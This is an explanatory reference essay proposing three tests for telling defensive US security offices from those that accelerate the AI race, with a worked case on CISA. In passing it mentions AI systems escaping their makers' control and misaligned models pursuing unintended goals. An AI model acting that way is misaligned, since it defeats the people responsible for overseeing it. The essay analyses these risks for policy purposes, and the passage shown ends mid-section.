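# How to tell defensive security agencies from those that speed up the AI race

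## What it means to judge a security agency as a safety partner

Much of the US government's power over artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, and the civilian departments that run weapons laboratories and control exports. Some of their offices have orders to protect the country from AI dangers, including AI systems that escape their makers' control, while others have orders to adopt AI before a rival does, nearly always China. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from AI systems, sometimes look for allies among these offices. A *safety partner* is a government office they might help, advise, fund, staff or supply with evidence to reduce severe risks from AI.

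Defensive agencies and those that speed up the AI race are hard to tell apart, partly because they use the same language. The June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and security promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). That wording could cover an office that patches hospital networks or one that gets new models into service faster.

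Three tests help distinguish defensive security agencies from those that speed up the AI race: what the agency has orders to do, whether it measures itself against China, and what control it has over the computing power behind the most capable models. The tests and their scoring scale are original to this reference, which bases them on published theory and evidence, and no agency uses them.

### What a partner gives and what it takes

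The most obvious thing outsiders lack is legal authority. An export office, unlike a think tank, can refuse a licence for a shipment of chips. But the federal government has little authority over the companies that develop AI models. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried an Associated Press account of the September 2026 safety pact, in which President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing". The pact is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

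Agencies also have classified information about threats, and sometimes early access to models for testing. The June 2026 order covers both. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and a programme of classified benchmarks for models. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models, the most capable ones. A safety researcher who took part in that process would see results that outsiders may never see.

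The defensive side also has less money than one might guess. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and has been called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since autumn 2026.

It is easier to overlook what a safety organisation can lose by partnering with an agency, starting with its credibility. Critics quoted in the same report fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. An outside group that had put its name to those findings would fall under the same suspicion. For most safety organisations, talent is scarcer than credibility, and an unstable agency can waste it. CAISSI, for example, gained and lost a director within days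 in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

Classified access comes with secrecy. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes. A researcher who learns something alarming may therefore be unable to publish it. Nuclear history suggests that secrecy also achieves less than its defenders hope. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. One of them, by Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that a leading AI team could not count on secrecy to hold rivals off while it caught up on safety work. Another, by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, argues that secrecy damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. Some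 secrets are still worth keeping, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, but a partner cannot assume that all classified information needs to be secret.

The last cost is added pressure to develop AI faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI firms use national-security language to argue against regulation. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who argued when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and spare developers European-style rules. A safety group that wins a meeting by warning what happens if China gets there first gives the officials it meets the same argument. Whether any partnership is worth these costs is a decision to make once the facts about an office are known.

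### Securitization and the security dilemma

Political scientists use the term *securitization* for the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of national survival, which then justifies exceptional measures and secrecy. The idea goes back to a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They argue that security is not an objective condition but a status an issue acquires when somebody succeeds in framing it as an existential threat. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies this account to AI.

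AI has often been framed this way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts that this framing works best on systems nobody has used yet, because no everyday experience contradicts it. Safety advocates also make a securitizing move when they warn that AI could end humanity. The warning may get them a hearing at the Pentagon, but officials there may conclude that the United States should build such AI first.

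Guo and Zhang mapped which words occur close together in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" appeared near "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". The American texts include a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked, so the finding is weak evidence about any particular office in 2026. Still, it is a good reason not to read much into the word "safety" in an office's charter.

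The *security dilemma*, best known from Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is that policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. Missile defence is the standard example. A shield that stops every incoming missile harms nobody by itself, but a rival that relies on its own missiles to deter attack would lose that protection and have reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists a leak-proof shield among the things that analysts fear advanced AI might make possible, and adds that such fears could make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified. The dilemma is worse when outsiders cannot tell defensive tools from offensive ones, which matters a good deal for the first test.

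*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, credits it with explaining how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. The same reasoning applies to security agencies. *Race-accelerating* means tending to make developers or rival states build or deploy more capable AI sooner, with less time for safeguards. The term describes effects rather than motives, so it can apply to an agency whose staff want only to protect the country, if what they build frightens a rival into hurrying.

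### What "race" means for AI

The AI race has no agreed definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) does not impose one on its contributors, and it cites an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

Hatz found that most scholars decline to call AI competition as a whole an "arms race", because an arms race is about weapons and AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many prefer "technology race", though they accept that a technology race can contain an arms race in military AI. The distinction is useful for judging agencies because an office that buys autonomous drones may be feeding an arms race while doing little to speed up the most capable general models. An office that gives AI developers supercomputer time may speed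 up those models while doing little to feed an arms race.

Who is racing whom is also in dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but in their own reading China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the US–China race narrative as largely a fiction and the actual race to AGI as mostly between companies with American headquarters. If that is right, an office can accelerate the race without involving China, by helping one American developer pull ahead of another. Formal models of racing, which bear on the second test, treat the number of competitors and the gap between them as unknowns to work out.

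In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that speed is dangerous. She argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race could shorten this period. Miles Brundage answers that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as systems become more capable. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which is hard to expect from agencies that classify their benchmarks. It is mainly about war between states and does little to address the worry that developers will run out of time to make their systems safe. That worry comes first when judging a safety partner, so the tests treat lost time as a harm.

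### Four departments, judged office by office

The tests apply to offices in four parts of the government:

- The Pentagon, officially the Department of Defense and since September 2025 the Department of War in the administration's usage, buys and fields AI for the armed forces.
- The intelligence agencies gather foreign secrets and guard American ones, and the NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon, now has the job of testing new AI models.
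- The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories, whose supercomputers are to support a platform for AI-driven science under the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).
- The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips and houses CAISSI.

None of these can sensibly be scored as a whole. CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both accelerates AI and works on testing it. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission "to accelerate AI innovation", with work in its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. In November it published CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model. A single score for NIST would average these two kinds of work and describe neither accurately. A single score for the Commerce Department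 would be worse, since it would also include the chip licences.

The unit to judge is therefore the *office*, meaning a bureau, centre or programme with its own orders and budget. A safety group already deals with an office, because it sends a researcher to a particular team and that team's chief decides what happens to the research.

Anyone scoring an office also has to check who currently gives it orders, though, because the people above it can influence its work and the organisation chart may be out of date. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary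 had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre.

### The three tests and how to score them

The first test concerns an office's *tasking*, which is what it has orders to do. A *defensive mission* is an order to prevent, detect, withstand or limit harm, including harm from AI systems themselves. A *fielding mission* is an order to build, buy or deploy AI capability, for the office's own use or for national advantage.

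The second test is whether an office has a *pacing benchmark*, meaning that it defines success as being ahead of a rival such as China or catching up with one. An office with such a benchmark can never finish, because each advance by the rival raises the target.

The third test concerns *frontier compute*, the computing power needed to train or run the most capable models. Because it is physical, it is easier to count and control than ideas, and Hatz notes that several proposals treat it much as nuclear treaties treat fissile material. An *operator* runs or buys frontier compute for its own use, while a *gatekeeper* can deny, license or inspect others' use of it.

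| Test | +1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Defensive mission | Both missions | Fielding mission |
| Measure of success | Harm avoided | Mixed | Lead over a rival |
| Frontier compute | Gatekeeper | No control | Operator |

Each score has a letter grade for the quality of its evidence. Grade A is law, money or observed conduct. Grade B is published orders and strategies. Grade C is statements, such as speeches and press releases. A score of "+1 (C)" on tasking means that officials describe the office as defensive but no stronger evidence supports this. Where the evidence conflicts, the score follows the evidence with the better grade.

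The ranking depends on how hard each signal is to send and to take back. A speech takes little effort. An executive order binds agencies, but the next president can quickly cancel it. The Biden administration's main order on AI, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lasted less than fifteen months. A later fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that he eliminated his predecessor's AI policies "immediately upon returning to office". Repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress, and money spent on one programme can't be spent on others.

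Conduct gets the top grade because it shows which orders an office actually carries out. CAISSI's stated job is to assess the safety of new AI systems, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News. The November draft guidance covers how to run evaluations, so it does not replace those reports. A partner who had read only the mission statement would have expected regular public test results.

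Grade A evidence also has weaknesses. Budgets trail decisions by a year or more, so a recent order can better predict what an office will do next. Much of the intelligence agencies' spending and conduct is secret, so outsiders have to rely on grade B and C evidence for the offices where they most want grade A evidence.

### Search for "SI" as well as "AI"

A change in the US government's terminology now makes this evidence harder to gather. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). Statutes keep the old term for now, and agencies need not rewrite older documents. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late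 November, to propose a legal definition and possible changes to the statutes.

A search for "AI" therefore finds the laws and the orders of 2025 but can miss an office's newest instructions. The November guidance, for example, is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). NIST's general page on the subject, online since 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST last modified it the day after the order. The one-word spelling, "superintelligence", is also worth searching for.

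The new term can also mislead a reader who does find the document. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. The order applies it to whatever the existing statute already called AI, and some experts find the label more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. An "SI" programme may be software that sorts maintenance records, so the label is no evidence that an office is involved with frontier models.

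## First test: is the office told to defend or to field capability?

The first test is based on Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma. Jervis argued that two variables mainly determine how much a state's way of protecting itself frightens its neighbours.

One question is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis measured this partly in money. If a state can offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces by spending less than a dollar on defence, an arms race tends to die down, because every response is smaller than the increase that provoked it. He also considered whether striking first brings a large gain, because if it does, a crisis can push two states into a war that neither wanted.

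The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Forts with fixed guns, for example, can't be used to invade. Jervis's nuclear example was the submarine-launched missile of the 1970s, which was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and was no use for hunting other submarines, so each superpower could build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Land-based missiles could be used to hit cities in retaliation or the rival's missiles in a first strike, so when one side bought more, the other was alarmed whatever the motive.

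The two variables produce four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: states that only want safety buy the same arms as aggressors and gain by striking first | The dilemma remains, but states can usually find policies that leave each other secure |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

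Jervis thought most of history came closest to the top right of this table. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, largely because leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. The available technology would have let France and Germany secure their frontiers by defence.

A single office can do little about the balance between offence and defence, but it has more influence over whether outsiders can recognise its work as defensive. The best evidence is what the office has been told to do.

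### When one tool serves both sides

The main objection to the test is that AI tools for defence can also be used for attack. Diplomats had a similar argument at the disarmament talks between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at.

Vulnerability discovery, the search for security flaws in software, is the clearest AI example. A model reads code, identifies where it might fail and tests whether it does. This work is the same for attackers and defenders until a flaw is found, when a defender writes a patch and an attacker writes a program that exploits the flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The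 report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattack and cyber defence.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. As a toy example of how this could work for software, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. The defender patches whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, on average 100 × *p* ×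 (1 − *p*). As both sides invest more and *p* rises, the average number of usable flaws goes from 9 when *p* is 10% to a peak of 25 at 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%.

The calculation is optimistic for defenders because it assumes that they patch at once and that new code brings no new flaws. Hospitals and water companies can take months to install a patch. But the calculation does show the value of a head start. If the defender's chance is 50% while the attacker's is still 10%, only 5 usable flaws remain. An office that gets strong models to defenders early can therefore reduce harm, even though the same models would help attackers.

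The objection rules out any test based on tools, but it is weaker against a test based on what an office is told to do. An office that reports each flaw to the software's maker differs from one that stores flaws for later break-ins, even if both run the same model. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary at the disarmament talks, gave the sceptics much the same reply. He said the lack of a fine line did not stop practical people from placing some things on one side or the other.

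A defensive mission makes an office less alarming, but not harmless. Jervis pointed out that aggressors want defences too, and that Hitler built fortifications in the west so that he could act more freely in central Europe. In the same way, a country with well-patched networks may feel safer attacking someone else's.

### Defensive work that needs strong models

An office that builds powerful AI doesn't necessarily accelerate the race, because some defensive missions can't succeed with weak tools. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defensive agenda for the United States and its allies, which it keeps separate from the question of how the armed forces should adopt AI. Under that agenda, governments would assess what hostile people and states could do with the most advanced models, and what could happen if developers lost control of a misaligned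 model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Zelikow and colleagues compare the next step, developing countermeasures, to vaccine research. Vaccine scientists have to work with dangerous pathogens and sometimes create them, so they work in costly high-containment laboratories. Zelikow and colleagues expect countermeasures against dangerous AI to involve advanced AI in the same way, perhaps including expensive models trained further on classified data.

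This argument is good but easy to abuse, because almost any weapons programme could claim that it has to build a threat to understand it. The vaccine comparison also suggests a way to check such a claim. A vaccine laboratory contains the pathogen and releases the vaccine, so a defensive AI office should be able to name the countermeasure it is working on and explain how it confines the dangerous model. If the model itself goes into general service, the office has a fielding mission, even if building the model also taught it about the threat.

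The essay also shows how easily the two kinds of mission mix. Alongside its defensive agenda, it urges the United States and its allies to "secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". An office that adopted the whole programme would be responsible for both defence and staying ahead of a rival in AI.

### What a rival can observe and believe

Jervis's second variable depends on what outsiders can see. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry about a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to prevail across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI could provide such an advantage, but a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first to prevent it.

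A promise of restraint requires almost no sacrifice, so a rival has little reason to believe it. Patell and Guest look instead at costly signals, such as commitments that carry heavy penalties if broken, and at "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make the threatening act very difficult or impossible. They identify two problems that powerful AI makes worse. The first is *power shift*: a country's present behaviour may reveal little about what it would do once it was far stronger, and today's heavy penalties may then seem trivial to it. The second is *type shift*: a government's aims can change, either because its personnel change or because the same people come to want different things.

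Both problems apply to offices as well as countries. A director may sincerely intend to use a model only for defence, but the next director may not, and the temptation to use it for other purposes grows with the model's power. This is another reason to grade a law above a policy memo. Published patches are better still in one respect, because a rival can inspect them and, once released, they protect everyone who installs them.

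Rivals may also ignore distinctions that look obvious in Washington. Patell and Guest cite research on reactions to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they could see a private firm's board-game program that way, they may not be reassured that a defensive office is formally separate. But rivals may not need full reassurance. A rival is likely to be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether America would abuse it, and Patell and Guest argue that somewhat greater confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking.

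### Why orders alone do not settle conduct

An office ordered both to field AI and to prevent harm may end up mostly fielding AI, even if nobody decides that it should. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them much better than others, rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest.

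A small example shows the mechanism. Let *x* be an office's effort on deploying AI systems and *y* its effort on avoiding harm. The staff care equally about both and value each unit of effort at 6. Their superiors can count deployed systems but not avoided disasters, so they add a reward *b* for each unit of *x*, in the form of promotions, budget and praise. Effort has a rising cost, and because the same people do both jobs, work on one makes the other harder. The office's payoff is:

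(6 + *b*)*x* + 6*y* − ½*x*² − ½*y*² − ½*xy*

The office does best when one more unit of either kind of effort would bring in exactly what it costs. That requires *x* + ½*y* = 6 + *b* and ½*x* + *y* = 6, which gives these results:

| Reward for deployment (*b*) | Effort on deployment (*x*) | Effort on avoiding harm (*y*) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

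With the largest reward, the office works 50% harder than it did at the start but does nothing to avoid harm, even though its staff value safety exactly as much as before. If a unit of harm avoidance is worth three times as much to the public as a unit of deployment, the total value of the office's work falls from 16 to 14 to 12 as the reward grows, while its published figures keep improving.

Holmström and Milgrom found that when an employer can measure one task but not another, it may do better to reward the measurable task weakly or not at all. Another remedy is to put the two tasks into separate jobs. This result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If avoiding harm made deployment easier, rewarding deployment would encourage both. Some AI testing does make deployment easier, since an army has little use for a model that leaks its secrets. But testing that might end in a refusal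 to deploy conflicts with the goal of deployment, and safety advocates usually care most about that kind.

Government offices rarely pay bonuses per system, but Eric Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied similar reasoning to federal agencies with several goals. He argues that an agency will tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with the ones it can easily show progress on. For decades, for example, the US Forest Service favoured timber, which it could count in board feet, over wildlife. Congress can split such an agency, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It can also give an outside agency a formal say in decisions where the goals conflict. A *dual-mission agency*, one that holds a defensive and a fielding mission under one leadership, is therefore likely to neglect its defensive mission unless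 someone outside the fielding chain protects it.

Armed forces also tend to favour offence, and Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) gives several reasons. Attacking reduces uncertainty, because the attacker carries out its own plan while the enemy has to improvise. Offensive forces also tend to justify larger budgets, and the complexity of their operations makes it harder for civilians to interfere. In Posen's account of the 1930s, the Royal Air Force favoured bombers, and civilian ministers pushed it to give more weight to the fighters that later defended Britain.

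The preference has exceptions, such as the French army of the same period, which planned for defence. Posen also gives a large role to outside threats and civilian intervention. His theory is about doctrine for war, so it applies less directly to an office that tests software. It is still a reason to look for civilian control when a defensive AI office belongs to a fighting service.

### Reading an office's tasking

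The first step is to look at the verbs in the statute or executive order that created the office. "Protect", "detect", "mitigate" and "respond" point to a defensive mission, while "accelerate", "adopt", "deploy" and "scale" point to fielding. Verbs such as "evaluate" and "secure" can fit either mission, depending on the purpose. Evaluating a model is defensive work if the aim is to decide whether it is too dangerous to release, but it is part of fielding if the aim is to decide which army unit should get it first.

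The budget comes next, because an office can have a task in its mandate for years without funding it. Budget requests usually break spending down by programme, so a reader can roughly sort the larger programmes into defence and fielding and compare the totals. A drop in one side's share over two or three years is often more informative than the share itself.

The next evidence is the set of measures that leaders answer for, which appear in strategies, performance plans and testimony to Congress. If a director reports the number of users, systems or contracts, the multitask model predicts that harm avoidance will suffer, even in an office with a balanced mandate. Measures such as the time taken to patch a flaw or the number of serious incidents are imperfect, but they direct effort towards avoiding harm.

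The final step is to find out who can stop a deployment. That person should be identifiable by name or at least by title, and their promotion should not depend on deployments going ahead. The best evidence that they have this power is that they have already refused a deployment.

The score follows from the four readings:

- **+1**: the mandate is defensive, most of the money goes to preventing or limiting harm, and leaders do not answer for the amount of AI they deploy.
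- **0**: the office has both missions, and someone responsible for the defensive one has money of their own and can delay or stop a deployment.
- **−1**: the mandate is to field capability, or the office has both missions but the defensive one lacks money or any power to stop a deployment.

Fielding AI counts against an office when it is a purpose in its own right. An office does not lose its +1 just for using AI, since nearly every office will soon use it for something, and a defender that runs a strong model to find and fix flaws is carrying out its mission.

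### CISA: a defensive mandate with little power

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, is a good first case because its mandate is so clear. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is not connected to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, despite the similar name. Nearly all of CISA's divisions share one mission, so a single score is fair.

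The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 created CISA in its present form. It directs the agency to lead cybersecurity and infrastructure protection programmes, help secure federal information systems and coordinate a national effort against risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It does not direct CISA to conduct cyberattacks or to field AI for national advantage. The NSA, by contrast, defends American systems and also breaks into foreign ones.

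The measures are defensive too. A strategy from October 2026 sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing CISA's capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Internal guidance from November covers what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). CISA therefore scores +1 (A) on tasking, with its statute as the main evidence.

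CISA's powers are much narrower than its mission. Under a 2014 law, the Department of Homeland Security can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and in 2017 it used one to make them remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. These directives don't cover the Pentagon's systems or those of the intelligence agencies. Private companies run most critical infrastructure. Under the 2018 act, CISA gives them technical help on request, and it can't stop an AI developer from releasing a model.

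CISA has also lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator that the agency had become less responsive. But the Homeland Security secretary promised in June to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*.

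The administration's budget request for 2027, however, would cut 867 positions and leave 2,865, a reduction of nearly a quarter, though Cybersecurity Dive notes that 301 of those positions were already vacant. The agency might carry out 240 fewer penetration tests, a fall of about 60%. In these tests, specialists try to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Spending would rise in some areas, including $66 million more to buy tools that monitor federal networks.

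Reports of the total cut differ widely. Greig gives more than $700 million, while AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, gives a net reduction of just over $385 million after internal adjustments and transfers, which would leave CISA with $2.49 billion. The baseline is also a problem. The administration released its request 27 days before the department's 2026 funding became law, so the request does not respond to what Congress provided, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Clark and Mannix's *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (2026) reported that the cut was still a proposal in October 2026 and that officials feared the president had compromised the agency.

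The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration ended. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported that Andersen, the acting director, had won praise, but that his legal time limit in the role would run out in November and no nominee was in sight. This is a small example of the type shift problem, since an outside partner's understanding with Andersen might not survive the next appointment.

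CISA has access to a frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos, on terms that others largely control. Mythos is especially good at finding unknown software flaws. On 10 June 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agency technology leaders lacked clear direction on how to get and use the model. A day later, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) described talks about having CISA scan federal networks with it. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA received full access to a preview version around that time, still without clear guidance.

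By July, CISA was using Mythos to search government code for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit. *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, so it is weaker evidence than the statute. The use fits CISA's defensive mission and could give the agency the head start that the vulnerability calculation favours. But CISA may lose access. Parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, in late June after the White House imposed limits, and CISA has less political weight than the NSA. Even with access, CISA still needs enough people to get the flaws fixed.

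## Second test: does the office measure itself against China?

Leaders of an office with a defensive mandate can still judge their work by how the United States compares with China. This test depends on the kind of comparison they make. Counting mentions of China won't identify the offices that are racing, because nearly every American security agency mentions China, often for good reason.

A *threat assessment* estimates what China could do to the United States, for example by using an AI model to break into power companies. A *product security assessment* checks whether a Chinese model is safe to use, as US government testers have done with several. A *pacing benchmark* measures whether the United States is ahead of China. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the office would do if a Chinese company released a much stronger model tomorrow.

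| Comparison | Typical phrase | Response to a stronger Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | "Hackers could use this model against our water systems" | Check whether the defences still hold |
| Product security assessment | "Federal staff should not install this model" | Test the new model |
| Pacing benchmark | "Sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | Ask for a stronger American model, sooner |

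The first two phrases are invented. The dominance phrase comes from President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes. The Pentagon's "speed wins" memo expresses a similar outlook.

Only the pacing benchmark, which measures an office against China, makes success depend on speed. An office that protects water systems succeeds if attacks on them fail, even if China has better models. But if the office's goal is to stay ahead of China, falling behind counts as failure even when it prevents every attack.

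The scoring rule follows from this:

- **+1**: leaders answer for harm avoided, and the office compares itself with China only to assess threats or products.
- **0**: leaders answer both for harm avoided and for a lead.
- **−1**: the main measure of success is being ahead of China or catching up with it.

A single document can go from assessing a threat to using China's progress to set its own deadlines. "China could have this weapon by 2029" is an assessment, but it becomes a race when the document adds "so we must have it by 2028". The recommendations and budget are therefore better evidence of whether an office measures itself against China than its description of the threat. An office that protects a lead by slowing China down, as an export office might, still scores −1 here because its target depends on China's progress, but it may earn a +1 as a gatekeeper on the third test.

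### Why reacting to a rival feeds on itself

The best-known model of this process is more than a century old. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

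Here *x* and *y* are two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms *a* and *b* measure what restrains each country, such as the burden of paying for its own arms. The terms *g* and *h* are grievances, which would make a country arm even if its neighbour were unarmed.

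A pacing benchmark in effect sets *k*. Smith's historical example is Britain's policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, which gave Britain a reason to build another ship each time a rival launched one.

Suppose that *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* all equal 1, that both countries start with no arms, and that they react to each other equally strongly, so *k* = *l*. Each country's arms then settle at 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1, but never settle if *k* is above 1.

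| Reaction (*k* and *l*) | Level after 10 time units | After 20 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 17 | 64 | 1,474 | Grows without limit |

Raising the reaction from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles it but makes the final level five times as high. A small further rise removes the limit on that level.

In general, arms levels settle down when *ab* is greater than *kl*. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) interprets this as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. Because *k* and *l* are multiplied, one nervous country is not enough to cause a runaway race if the other stays fairly calm. With *l* at 0.5, *k* would have to exceed 2 to cause one. But a one-sided increase still leaves both countries more heavily armed. If only *k* rises,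 from 0.5 to 0.9, the levels go from 2 each to about 3.5 and 2.7.

In Faria and Martynyuk's version of the model, both reaction and restraint come after a fixed delay. Once that delay passes a threshold, even two countries that would otherwise settle down begin to swing more and more widely. If the time unit in the example is a year, the threshold under their formula is nearly 13 months when *k* and *l* are 0.5, and about 10 months when they are 0.9. An intelligence estimate followed by a budget cycle can easily take longer than that.

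The equations are hard to confirm, even where military spending fits them. Richardson tested them on the spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew roughly as the equations predict. But Smith points out that pressures inside each country, such as lobbying by the arms industry, could produce the same growth without any reaction to a rival. Surveys have found limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear.

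It is also unclear what *x* should measure. For AI it might be spending, chips or test scores, and each could give a different answer. A group of three countries can be unstable even when every pair in it is stable, so a calculation for America and China alone may be too reassuring. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are therefore a poor forecast, but they describe a pacing benchmark fairly well, because it commits an office in advance to reacting.

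### How a race uses up safety

In Richardson's model, countries only accumulate arms. In AI, the greater worry is that developers will take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice.

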